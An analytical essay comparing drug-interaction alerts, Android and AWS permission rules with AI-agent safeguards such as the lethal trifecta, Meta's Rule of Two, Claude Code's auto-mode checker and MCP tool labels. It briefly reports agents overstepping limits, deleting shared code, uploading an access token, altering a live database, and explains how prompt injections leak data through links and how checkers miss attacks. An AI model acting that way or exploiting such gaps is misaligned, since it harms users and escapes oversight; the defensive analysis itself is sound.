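Removing the lowest category would have halved the number of alerts without missing any of the 35 problems. Keeping only the highest category would have made the alerts far more precise but missed 31 of the problems. Many of those were mundane. For example, five patients taking the stomach drug omeprazole with citalopram or escitalopram needed only a switch to a similar stomach drug.

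The alerts outside the 9% may still have been useful. The patients' own doctors had been able to see them, and some may have ordered a blood test or told a patient to take two drugs at different times in response. The two reviewers also disagreed at first about 14% of the alerts, so the count of 35 is a matter of judgment.

There is little direct evidence that fewer alerts work better. The Harvard-affiliated practices had been pruning their rules for years, and their 60% override rate is lower than the pooled 79.8%. *OntoPharma* describes a hospital system that produced an average of 1.4 alerts for each patient who had any, and doctors accepted 48.7% of them. But the practices and the hospital may differ from others in many ways besides the number of alerts. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, summarizes a 2010 study in which targeted alerts led doctors at a teaching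 hospital to prescribe fewer inappropriate drugs to older patients. These results suggest that pruning is sensible, but they measure what doctors prescribed or accepted, not whether fewer patients were hurt.

### From advice to quality measure

Medicare's administrators, insurers and developers of quality measures have used the Beers Criteria to decide which drugs count as high-risk when scoring care. In a typical measure, an insurer uses its payment records to count the older members who filled prescriptions for a listed drug. Those records rarely give the reason for a prescription, so justified prescriptions are counted as mistakes, the problem that the Beers panel warned about.

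A doctor can override an alert but not a quality measure. An insurer can raise its score on the measure by requiring approval before it pays for a listed drug, or by not covering the drug. Some patients will then get a safer treatment. Others may pay for the same pills themselves, and the insurer's score will improve because it no longer has a record of the prescription, even though those patients still take the drug.

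Interaction counts have the same weakness. Tukukino and colleagues note that researchers have begun to include drug interactions among the standard outcomes for studies of prescribing, but they doubt that alerts are a good indicator of problems. In their data, 17 of the 35 justified actions were to separate the times at which a patient took two drugs or to order a laboratory test. These actions leave both drugs on the patient's list, so the alert would remain. A clinic that did everything the reviewers recommended would remove at most 18 of its 405 alerts, and probably fewer, because some of the other actions were only to look for more information or lower a dose. It could remove more alerts by ending the 20 warfarin combinations, though its doctors were already monitoring those properly.

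## Earlier lists of dangerous permission combinations in phones and cloud accounts

Software that checks permissions has better information than drug-interaction software, which relies on a medical record that may be missing a drug. An Android phone keeps track of which permissions each app has, and an app without the microphone permission can't record sound. Security researchers have used such records to look for dangerous combinations on phones and in cloud accounts. Accountants had a rule against dangerous combinations long before smartphones or cloud accounts existed.

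### Creating a supplier and paying it

An employee who can both add suppliers to a company's accounts and approve payments can invent a supplier, submit a false invoice and collect the money. The traditional remedy is separation of duties, under which no one may both create a supplier and pay it, so the theft takes two dishonest people instead of one. Both duties are ordinary and necessary. The danger of combining them is clear from how the theft would work, so the rule doesn't depend on fraud statistics.

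Accounting software can enforce the rule in two ways. In the stricter version, an auditor draws up a table of conflicting duties, and the software blocks anyone who has the supplier role from getting the payment role. The looser version lets an employee hold both permissions but not use both on the same supplier. The software records who created each supplier and rejects that person's approval of payments to that supplier. This suits an office where three people cover for each other, but the software has to keep a history of every transaction. For an AI agent, the first method would mean checking its tools before a session starts, and the second, checking what it has already done in the session.

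Even this simple rule misses cases. An employee who can't create a supplier may still be able to change an existing supplier's bank details, with the same result. Two employees who conspire can pass every check. The rule also raises false alarms. A firm with one bookkeeper breaks it every day, usually without any theft. Such firms often have the owner review the payments instead.

### Kirin's nine rules

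In 2009, William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University described Kirin, a security check for Android phones. At the time, an app listed all the permissions it requested, and the phone's owner had to accept them all or not install the app. Kirin checked the list before installation and blocked the app if the list matched any of nine rules, most of which named two or three permissions.

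The researchers derived the rules by reasoning about attacks. They began with what was worth protecting on a phone, such as the microphone, the owner's location and text messages. For each, they worked out how ordinary apps use it, how an attacker might abuse it, and which abilities the attacker would need. They then kept the rules that a program could check from an app's configuration alone.

To eavesdrop on phone calls, for example, an app has to detect that a call has started, record sound and send the recording somewhere. One rule therefore blocked any app that requested access to the phone's call state, the microphone and the internet. Another blocked apps that requested the phone's precise location, internet access and permission to start when the phone is switched on, because such an app could track its owner without being opened. Writing rules this way is closer to predicting a drug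 interaction from pharmacology than to counting recorded injuries. The researchers had little choice, since there was hardly any Android malware to study in 2009.

The researchers tested the rules on 311 of the most popular apps in Google's store. The rules flagged ten, or 3%, which made them far more selective than the Beers Criteria, which flagged 90% of hospital patients in Dublin. The researchers judged that five of the ten apps had dangerous functions and that people should install them only with extreme caution, while the other five had a reasonable need for the permissions they requested. Half the flags were therefore justified by what the apps could do, whether or not they had harmed anyone. But a test on popular apps couldn't show how much malware the rules would miss.

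### Permission sets as signs of malware

In *Using Probabilistic Generative Models for Ranking Risks of Android Apps*, Peng, Gates and colleagues (2012) tested Kirin's rules on 378 malicious apps. The rules caught close to 39% of them and wrongly flagged 4% of ordinary apps from Google's store. The researchers had 71,331 store apps after removing near-duplicates, so a 4% rate means about 2,850 false alarms, compared with about 147 correct flags on the malware. Only about one flag in twenty would be right in this mix of apps, and the proportion in an actual store would depend on how much malware it contains.

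Peng and colleagues did better by scoring apps according to how unusual their requests were. Their simplest model starts with the share of apps that ask for each permission. Suppose (with invented figures) that 80% of apps ask for internet access and 4% ask to send text messages. If requests were independent, 3.2% of apps would ask for both (0.8 × 0.04) and 76.8% would ask for internet access only (0.8 × 0.96). Apps that ask for both are rarer, so they get a higher risk score. All the models they tried gave a randomly chosen malicious app a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one at least 94% of the time.

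The simplest model treats every permission separately and so cannot represent dangerous combinations, yet it outperformed Kirin's hand-written combinations. The models that could learn which permissions tend to occur together did only slightly better. For the malware of that period, the rarity of individual permissions provided much of the useful information. This suggests that reasoning like Kirin's about eavesdropping, even if correct, covered a small part of what malicious apps were doing.

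Some obvious rules would have flagged too many apps to be useful. Peng and colleagues cite a survey of 956 Android apps in which 93% of the free ones and 82% of the paid ones asked for at least one permission that Android classed as dangerous. Almost every app with access to personal information also had internet access, so a warning about that pair would have appeared on nearly all of them. Windows had a similar problem with its prompts for administrator rights, and Microsoft conceded that users answered "yes" to about 90% of them. The prompts may still have done some good, since the share of user sessions in which they appeared fell from half to about 30%. Peng and colleagues take this as a sign that developers had begun writing programs that didn't need the extra rights.

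In other cases, even examining an app closely doesn't show whether it was right to flag it. One developer had published more than a thousand nearly identical apps that displayed a themed picture, such as one of Justin Bieber, whenever a text message arrived. The Bieber app requested 17 permissions, some of them only for its advertising networks. Peng and colleagues examined its code and found nothing obviously malicious. However, it had permission to intercept outgoing calls and didn't use it. A later version could have started doing so without notice to the owner, because Android announced an update's permissions only if they were new.

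More recent detectors learn the warning signs from thousands of labeled apps and are very accurate on familiar data. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Domain Shift in Permission-Based Android Malware Detection*, Islam and Khan (2026) trained five of these detectors on a collection of 29,332 apps, and they were about 97% accurate on apps from that collection. On a second collection, which other researchers had assembled from different sources, accuracy fell to 69–73%, and the detectors caught only 52–60% of the malware. Many of the malicious apps they missed had permissions that resembled those of the first collection's harmless apps more than those of its malware.

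Part of the trouble is that a permission can mean different things depending on what else the app requests. In the second collection, permission to send text messages could point strongly towards malware in some apps and slightly away from it in others. Islam and Khan also reversed the test, training detectors on the second collection and testing them on the first. When the detectors used only the most informative permissions, four of the five did better on average on the unfamiliar apps, although all five did slightly worse on familiar ones. A long list of warning signs may partly reflect quirks of the collection it came from.

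Malware authors can also respond to a list, which drugs cannot. Alkinoon, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Evolving Permission Usage in Android Apps*, argue that malicious apps have learned to ask for less in order to avoid detection. They point to the number of malicious apps requesting precise location, which fell from 101 in 2019 to 31 in 2023. But the number of malicious apps in which they found any permissions also fell, from 110 to 33, so the share hardly changed:

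| Apps requesting precise location | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 101 of 110 (92%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Benign | 533 of 593 (90%) | 886 of 918 (97%) |

The argument could still be right. Alkinoon and colleagues found no permissions in 68 of the 101 malicious apps from 2023, and if those apps really requested none, malware now requests far fewer permissions than it used to. But the researchers searched the apps' decompiled code, and malware writers often disguise their code, so the search may have missed some requests. The table does show that a request for location is of almost no use in telling whether an app is malicious.

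### Permissions that add up in Amazon's cloud

Companies that rent computers and storage from Amazon Web Services (AWS) give each employee and program a set of permissions. Some permissions, often in combination, let their holder gain more power than the company intended. Security researchers call this privilege escalation.

For example, one permission lets a user start a virtual computer, and another lets a user assign an existing role, which is a set of permissions, to a computer or service. Either can be granted for good reasons. A user with both may be able to start a computer with a role more powerful than their own and use that role's permissions, which in the worst case give control of the whole account.

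Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding.cloud* (2025) traces how the list of such paths has grown. In 2018 the researcher Spencer Gietzen described 21, each consisting of one or more permissions. In 2021 another researcher, Seth Art, added ten, most of them after reading the source code of a tool that looks for such paths. Art's public catalogue for Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software, had 65 when it opened in December 2025, and he still had some older ones to add.

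Some of this growth comes from close variants of known dangers, which Art lists separately, partly because a scanner may detect one and miss another. Amazon also keeps adding services, and each can bring new versions of an old problem. In many of the paths, a user assigns a powerful role to something new that runs code, and the principle is the same whichever service runs it. A rule for that whole group could cover a service Amazon hasn't launched yet, much as the Beers entry for benzodiazepines covers flurazepam without naming it, but someone would still have to notice that the new service can run code.

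By June 2026, Art had used language models to identify over a dozen more privilege escalation paths in AWS, which he describes in *Discovering New AWS Privilege Escalation Paths with an AI-Driven Workflow* (2026). Some of the attacks the models generated didn't work, so he tested every candidate before publishing it.

### Named, enforced and documented

Art can check whether a combination of permissions is dangerous by trying it in a test account, and anyone else can repeat the test. A pharmacologist can't run a similar test by giving volunteers increasing doses of an opioid and a benzodiazepine, because the combination could stop their breathing. Datadog Security Labs' *Introducing Pathfinding Labs* offers more than 100 ready-made environments for testing permissions, most of them for privilege escalation. Security teams can also use them to check whether their own tools raise an alarm.

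Such tests are possible because permissions have fixed names, so researchers can be sure they are writing about the same one. The system also enforces permissions, so a user without permission to start a computer can't start one. Amazon and Google document what each permission allows, which gives people writing rules a starting point. Agent tools often lack these advantages. In the Model Context Protocol, for instance, the server that supplies a tool also supplies the label describing its behavior.

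Android's internet permission lets an app contact any address, so Kirin could not determine from an app's documented permissions whether it sent recordings to the phone owner's backup or to a stranger. Android now grants that permission automatically, but it asks the owner before an app uses the camera or location.

### Missed paths and harmless matches

The lists were well documented but incomplete. In 2021 Art tested four open-source scanners, which detected between 14 and 22 of the 31 paths he had collected. When the larger catalogue opened in 2025, every open-source tool that Datadog had evaluated missed the same 27 of its 65 paths (42%), so a company could fix everything those tools reported and still have an open path.

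haitmg.pl's *5 AWS IAM Privesc Scanners vs 57 Paths* (2026) later reported a wider spread of results among five scanners, from 93% of the paths detected by cloud-audit to 7% by CloudFox. But cloud-audit's developer wrote the comparison, and 25 of the 57 paths came from the tool's own catalogue. The published totals imply that cloud-audit found all 25 of those, while its nearest rival, Prowler, found six. Prowler came first on the other 32 paths, finding 31 to cloud-audit's 28. The Irish study of STOPP had a similar weakness, since its judges had helped to write the list, and a list will naturally do well at finding what its authors already had in mind.

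All these percentages also leave out undiscovered paths. Suppose a scanner had detected all 65 paths in December 2025. If that catalogue included none of Art's later discoveries, the unchanged scanner's coverage would have dropped to 83% or less by June.

False alarms arise because the right permissions may not be enough for escalation. The pair described earlier gives a user no extra power if the account has no more powerful role that a new computer can take on. Permission to change the code of a small program already in the account, another entry, is useless for escalation if there are no such programs, if none has powers the user lacks, or if nothing ever runs them. Art lists these conditions for each path and says they are among the hardest things to teach, even to professional security testers. Bishop Fox's *IAM Vulnerable* concludes that no tool it assessed could find all the known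 paths and also remove all the false alarms.

Some newer software examines the whole account instead of looking for listed combinations. SpecterOps' *AWSHound* (2026) describes a program that maps which users and roles can take control of which others, then searches the map for routes. It can therefore find a chain of several steps in which no single user has a suspicious set of permissions. But SpecterOps says it is "genuinely hard to tell which attack paths are real" in Amazon's cloud. The routes can also change without anyone editing a user's permissions. If an administrator creates a powerful new role, a user whose permissions were previously harmless may be able to take over the account.

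## The lethal trifecta and Meta's Rule of Two

Agent tools do not have fixed names as Amazon's permissions do, and anyone can publish a new tool. The two best-known rules about risky tool combinations therefore describe broad abilities instead of naming products.

### Why data theft takes three abilities

In June 2025, Willison described the lethal trifecta as the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send the data out. Untrusted content means any text or image an attacker could control.

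The attack on Email-Bot needs all three abilities, so completely removing any one of them prevents the theft. Without untrusted content the attacker can't give the agent instructions, without private data there is nothing worth stealing, and without a way to send data out the attacker never receives what the agent gathers.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent has all three abilities in the trifecta. Access to an inbox provides two of them, because the contents are private and anyone can write to it. A tool that can't send messages may still leak data. Willison points out that an agent can pass on stolen information by requesting a web page, loading an image or showing its user a link to click, because the web address can contain the stolen text. A single tool may provide all three abilities, so counting an agent's tools is little help.

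When researchers report a data leak in a company's own product, the company usually fixes it by blocking the route through which the data leaves. It can't do that for users who combine tools from several suppliers, so Willison advises them to avoid the lethal trifecta altogether.

### What Meta changed

An attacker who controls an agent may want to do something other than steal data, such as delete files or send phishing messages to the owner's friends. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, acknowledges that the trifecta doesn't cover these attacks. Meta's Rule of Two, published in October 2025, does cover them:

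| Willison's trifecta | Meta's Rule of Two | Short name used below |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to untrusted content | Processing untrustworthy inputs | Untrusted input |
| Access to private data | Access to sensitive systems or private data | Sensitive access |
| Communicating externally in a way that could steal data | Changing state or communicating externally | Power to act |

"Changing state" means altering anything, for example by deleting a file, paying a deposit or editing a database. Until researchers find a way to detect and refuse prompt injections reliably, the rule allows an agent no more than two of the three properties in one session. An agent that needs all three shouldn't run on its own, and its actions need a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

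Meta's Rule of Two takes its name and form from an older rule for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser. Willison dates the older rule to 2019 in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*. It allows code to do at most two of three things, which are to process untrustworthy input, use a programming language prone to memory errors, and run with high privilege. Chrome's security team generally rejects new code that does all three.

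Like the Beers rule against three or more drugs that act on the central nervous system, the Rule of Two applies to classes, so it covers tools that nobody has released yet. But the Beers rule counts drugs, so a patient on three antidepressants breaks it. Meta's rule counts properties, so an agent with ten tools for reading private files has only one of them, and an agent with a single powerful email tool may have all three.

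Somebody still has to decide which properties a tool has, and the answer depends on the tool's permissions. An email tool has the power to act if it can send email to anyone, but arguably not if it can only save drafts. A drug's class, by contrast, doesn't depend on who takes it, so a pharmacist can look up zolpidem and see that it is a Z-drug.

### Email-Bot under each permitted pair

Meta works through three ways of making Email-Bot comply.

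Email-Bot can keep its access to sensitive data and its power to act if it reads mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. This keeps the spam message out of its context window. But the bot will also miss messages from new customers and delivery companies, and an attacker can still reach it by hacking a friend's account.

An agent can still process untrusted input and take actions if it has no access to sensitive data or systems. Meta's example is an agent in a test environment for training. Email-Bot could then do little harm, but it also couldn't search its owner's inbox, which was much of the reason for having it.

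The most practical arrangement is probably to let the agent process untrusted input and access sensitive data, but restrict the messages it sends. Email-Bot can then read everything, but a person must check its drafts to anyone who isn't a trusted recipient. This is somewhat less convenient for the owner, but the assistant can still do most of its work.

Meta gives three more hypothetical agents, one for each pair:

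| Agent | What it keeps | What its developers restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | Untrusted input, sensitive access | A person confirms every booking or payment, and the agent can't open web addresses it has made up itself |
| Web research assistant | Untrusted input, power to act | The browser runs in isolation, without the user's logged-in accounts |
| Internal coding agent | Sensitive access, power to act | Filters admit material according to who wrote it, and people review what the filters wrongly exclude |

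Most of these designs limit a property without removing it. The travel assistant still makes payments, and Email-Bot still sends mail to people on a list. Whether such an agent complies depends on what its developers mean by "trusted", so the rule looks like an explicit criterion but leaves a good deal to judgment.

### Switching pairs within a session

An agent can sometimes switch from one pair to another within a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts by using the internet without access to internal systems. It then permanently loses external communication and gains access to the internal systems. Even if the agent follows an instruction that a web page planted in its context window, it can no longer send out what it finds.

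The switch has to be one-way. If the agent got its internet connection back, it would have the planted instruction and the internal data in its context window, and a way to send the data out.

Meta leaves readers to work out which other switches are safe. The answer follows from the fact that an agent can't unread anything within a session:

| Starts with | Switches to | Could an attacker steal data? |
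|---|---|---|
| Untrusted input, power to act | Untrusted input, sensitive access | No, if the power to act stays off |
| Sensitive access, power to act | Untrusted input, sensitive access | No, if the power to act stays off |
| Untrusted input, power to act | Sensitive access, power to act | Yes, the stranger's text is still there |
| Untrusted input, sensitive access | Sensitive access, power to act | Yes, the stranger's text is still there |
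| Untrusted input, sensitive access | Untrusted input, power to act | Yes, the private data is still there |
| Sensitive access, power to act | Untrusted input, power to act | Yes, the private data may still be there |

The only safe switches are those that end with the power to act turned off. Software can turn that power off in the middle of a session, but the contents of a private file or web page stay in the context window even after the agent closes it. A program that checks only which tools are currently on would approve all six switches, so it also needs a record of what the agent has read.

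### What the rule leaves out

Meta lists several dangers the rule isn't meant to address, including an agent's own mistakes and false statements, excessive privileges, spam, and help that an agent gives to attackers. The rule also doesn't cover the lesser effects of prompt injection, such as a wrong answer. Meta wants developers to apply the rule alongside least privilege, the older principle that a program should have only the access its job requires.

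Neither the lethal trifecta nor the Rule of Two covers agents' own mistakes, which is a large omission. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's internal log of incidents with its own agents. One agent deleted shared copies of code after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to alter the structure of a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeager models, not attackers. The Rule of Two permits an agent to have both sensitive access and the power to act, and such an agent could do all of these things without reading any untrusted text.

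Meta's original diagram labeled every pair of properties "safe". Willison, who otherwise liked the rule a lot, objected that an agent that takes untrusted input and can change things can do harm even without access to private data. He added that an exception for that pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that sensitive access covers any system that matters, not only private ones. An agent without that access can make changes freely only in places like a sandbox, an isolated environment where the changes can't hurt its user. Meta still replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

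Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection by definition, but it requires somebody to decide in advance which systems matter. That is difficult for Meta's own research assistant, which has no sensitive access but fills out forms on other people's websites. An attacker who took it over could use it to send spam. "Lower risk" is the better label because, even if the assistant's user lost nothing, the owners of those websites would have to deal with the spam.

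### Asking a person first

Meta's exception for human approval depends on people reading what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large test of whether they do. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software, and it traditionally asked its user before running most commands. In auto mode, a model-based checker reviews those commands and blocks the ones it classifies as dangerous.

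A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers to do coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran even if the tester approved it.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The checker blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

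| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the checker stopped on its own. Testers also got worse during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Doctors likewise override about four in five drug interaction alerts.

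There are two reasons to discount the result a little. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. But these problems would have to be large to account for a gap of 75 percentage points.

Anthropic's data from ordinary use are less conclusive. Users approve 97% of permission requests, but most of those requests are probably harmless. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But people may choose the two modes for different kinds of work, and a model did the grading.

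Human approval looks more promising when Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, which users reject 39% of the time. People seem to look more carefully when requests are infrequent and they understand what is at stake. Email-Bot's owner might do reasonably well at checking three drafts a day, each a few sentences long, but badly at checking eighty. Anthropic's study is strong evidence against relying on constant requests, yet many people would be tempted to apply Meta's exception that way.

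### How far to trust the automatic checker

If people make poor reviewers, a checker like Anthropic's might qualify as Meta's other "reliable means of validation". Anthropic says it tried to keep attackers from influencing the checker by showing it the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages and files the agent has read, where an injection would be. The checker doesn't see the agent's explanations either, in case they lead it to a bad decision. A separate program scans incoming content and adds a warning if something looks like an injection.

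An earlier version of the checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who says "clean up the PR" hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the code's history.

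Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test agents' resistance to prompt injection by running 72 attack scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The attacks succeeded in 5.83% of attempts against OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol with its own automatic reviewer.

That result is impressive, but it provides little evidence about the checker, because Anthropic's latest models resisted almost all the attacks on their own. With the checker off, the average attack success rate against them was 0.09%, or about one attempt in 1,100.

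Even with no successes in 720 attempts, the true success rate could be as high as about 0.4% if the attempts were independent. But the attempts used only 72 different attacks. Treating each attack as a single trial raises the upper limit to about 4%, even for attacks of the same kind.

Real attackers may also try harder. The designers of these attacks tuned them against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the test. Willison describes *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), in which 14 researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defenses and kept adjusting their attacks until they worked. They got past most of the defenses more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

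In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that the checker is better than asking people to approve everything. He notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asks for more independent confirmation of the injection results.

In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, Willison (2026) relays a claim by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that one attack got harmful code past auto mode about 80% of the time. Willison later added a correction that the attack wasn't a classic prompt injection, because the agent never followed a stranger's hidden instructions. The attack therefore doesn't contradict the Trajectory Labs result, but it does show that attackers can succeed by other methods.

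### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI lets users remove one part of the trifecta by turning on Lockdown Mode, which restricts how ChatGPT can send information out. The restrictions are fixed, so they don't depend on a model recognizing an attack. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced the setting in February for business, education and healthcare plans, and OpenAI extended it to personal accounts in June.

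An injected instruction could normally make ChatGPT request a page from the attacker's website with private data in the address. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT reads only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network and the attacker's website receives nothing.

The user gives up a lot in return. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date or missing. ChatGPT can't use agent mode, run long research tasks, download files for analysis, or retrieve images from the web. OpenAI recommends the setting for people who handle sensitive data, such as executives and security teams, and not for most users. People with personal accounts can turn it off for a single chat.

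The protection is also narrower than the name suggests. Injected instructions can still reach ChatGPT through an uploaded file or a stored web page and make its answers wrong. The setting doesn't affect Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company workspaces, administrators choose which connected apps remain available, and an app that can write somewhere public may again let data leak out. OpenAI warns that some risk may remain through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities", which any list of tool combinations will also miss.

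Willison approves of the design because external communication is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to remove without making an agent useless. He also concludes that if some users need Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT's ordinary settings don't reliably protect everyone else from a determined attacker.

### Fixed rules or model-based checks

The main argument for fixed rules is that attackers can keep trying. Willison calls blocking 99% of attacks "a failing grade" in application security. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A rule that blocks all external communication works the same way on every attempt, however the attack is worded.

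This is only true if the rule covers every way data can leave the system. Anthropic had a fixed rule about which web addresses Claude could open, and in July 2026 Willison described how a researcher had used a kind of link the rule didn't cover to extract a user's name, city and employer. Anthropic then closed the gap. When a fixed rule fails, a developer can usually find out exactly why and repair it, which is much harder with a model that misjudged one case in a hundred.

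Recent models also resist attacks better than the 1% example suggests. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an AI assistant to try to make it reveal a secret, and nobody succeeded. The assistant was running Claude Opus 4.6, with written instructions never to disclose secrets because of an email's contents. Willison takes this as a sign that training is working, but he still wouldn't rely on it where an attack could do irreversible damage.

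A model-based check, such as Anthropic's, can also compare each action with the user's request. The Rule of Two treats emailing a colleague and emailing an attacker as the same ability, unless somebody has listed trusted recipients. Anthropic's checker can also catch mistakes that involve no attacker. In one case Anthropic reports, an employee asked for an account with read-only access to billing, and the checker stopped Claude from granting full administrative control.

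People are also more likely to leave such a check switched on than a strict rule, which can't protect them once they disable it. By June 2026, a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started with permission requests turned off entirely, and 62% of users had at some point turned them off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

Developers can use both a fixed list and a checker. Anthropic's system starts with a fixed list of harmless tools that skip the checker, and it suspends broad permissions that would let dangerous commands bypass it. Anthropic acknowledges that "any list will inevitably be incomplete" and advises against replacing careful human review of critical systems with the checker.

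A fixed restriction on what an agent can send seems to offer better protection than a checker when the agent reads both strangers' mail and a company's secrets, because one successful attack may be enough. A coding agent that works only with its owner's files is more likely to do harm by mistake. The Rule of Two would let that agent run unsupervised, but a checker would probably catch most of its worst errors.

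## Tool labels, and products in which a tool could do more than assumed

A program can apply the Rule of Two only if somebody has worked out which of the three properties each tool has. If a developer believes a tool can only read web pages when it can also send data to a stranger, the agent may have all three properties while the program counts two. The Model Context Protocol has standard tool labels, but they leave out some of the information needed to apply the rule, and a malicious server can supply false ones. Companies have also misjudged what their own tools could do.

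### The four labels

Since March 2025, MCP has let servers attach tool annotations, which are labels describing how a tool behaves. Apart from a display name, there are four, and each answers a yes-or-no question:

| Label | Question | Answer to assume if the label is missing |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| destructiveHint | If it makes changes, could it delete or overwrite something? | Yes |
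| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| openWorldHint | Does it deal with outside people or systems? | Yes |

A client, the program that connects the model to the servers, can use the answers to determine when to involve the user. It might run a read-only tool without confirmation but show a warning before running a destructive one. The third label helps determine whether the client should retry a call that failed halfway, since it is harmless to set a thermostat to 20 degrees twice but harmful to pay an invoice twice.

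The labels are optional, and by default a client should assume the worst about a tool that has none. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote in March 2026 that many servers lack labels and that clients vary in how strictly they follow the defaults. A client that followed the defaults fully might ask for confirmation at every call to an unlabeled tool, even one that only looks up the weather. Users who see that many requests tend to pay less attention to each one, as happened with Claude Code.

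### What the labels can't express

Here are five invented tools, with the labels that an honest author would probably give them:

| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open world | Parts of the lethal trifecta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a word in a built-in dictionary | Yes | – | No | None |
| Look up a salary in the company's payroll | Yes | – | No | Private data |
| Search the owner's inbox | Yes | – | Unclear | Private data, untrusted content |
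| Open a web page | Yes | – | Yes | Untrusted content, outside communication |
| Send an email | No | No | Yes | Outside communication |

MCP has no label for private data, so the dictionary tool and the payroll tool get identical labels. A client that relied on the labels couldn't identify which tool to keep away from an agent that reads mail from strangers.

The other two parts of the trifecta share a single label, openWorldHint, which doesn't show whether a tool brings in strangers' text, sends data out, or does both. The read-only label doesn't separate these cases, because a tool that opens web pages changes nothing but can still leak data through the addresses it requests. The destructive label doesn't help either, because sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing. A client that warned only about destructive tools would give no warning when an agent emailed the whole payroll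 to a stranger.

It is unclear whether the inbox counts as external. The maintainers note that "external" might mean outside the company's network or outside the user's own machine. An inbox may be on the company's server, yet anyone can put text in it. The maintainers recommend treating whatever a tool considers external as a possible source of untrusted content.

A reader of Willison's newsletter proposed three labels matching the trifecta, which would show whether a tool reads private data, whether it takes in untrusted content, and whether it can send data out. The client would then prevent all three from being combined in one run. It could also mark a session as tainted once a tool had brought in untrusted text, and require more approvals after that. The mark would give the client part of the record it needs when an agent switches from one pair of properties to another.

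### Why clients should distrust an unknown server

A server writes the labels for its own tools, so a malicious server can label a tool read-only and use it to delete files. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, raised this problem while reviewing the original proposal. He thought the labels would be very useful if clients could trust them, but wondered what clients could do with them otherwise. Basil Hosmer, another participant in the discussion, argued that clients should ignore all labels from untrusted servers.

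As a compromise, the specification defines every label as a hint. Clients must treat a label as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server, and each client decides how much weight to give it.

A client can safely act on a label that calls for more caution, even if it doesn't trust the server, because a malicious server has little to gain by describing its own tool as destructive. The client needs a trustworthy source only for a label that calls for less caution.

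A server that was trustworthy when the user installed it may not stay that way. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* points out that a developer can read the code of a locally installed tool and keep using the same version, but the owner of a remote tool can change it at any time after the user approves it. A trustworthy server can also deliver text that shouldn't be trusted. For example, a GitHub connector that has passed every malware check may load a project description in which somebody has hidden instructions.

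Most clients treat a server as trusted once the user installs it. As of March 2026, no MCP client let users filter tools by label, and none showed the labels in its approval requests. The closest equivalent in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users enable. The mode covers only GitHub's own tools, so an agent that reads private code through them could still send it to a stranger with an email tool from another server.

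### Proposals for new labels

By March 2026, MCP had five open proposals for new labels or closely related features. GitHub and OpenAI jointly wrote one, on trust and sensitivity, after finding gaps in their own use of MCP. Another would add a broad set of labels for company governance and for display to users. The other three, unsafeOutputHint, secretHint and trustedHint, were narrower.

The proposals were all still drafts when an interest group formed to consider them together. The group's charter, which the Model Context Protocol project dates to April 20, 2026, puts the number of proposals at six and gives a non-exhaustive list of four drafts for discussion. The list includes the two broader proposals from March but not the three narrower ones. The group can only make recommendations, and changes to the specification must go through a separate process.

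The group is also considering whether to label a tool's individual responses as well as the tool. A label on an inbox search has to cover everything the search might return. With a label on each response, a server could mark a stranger's newsletter as untrusted and a contract as confidential. This would give the client much more information about what the agent had read, but the server would have to classify every email correctly, and one mistake might be enough to let an attack through.

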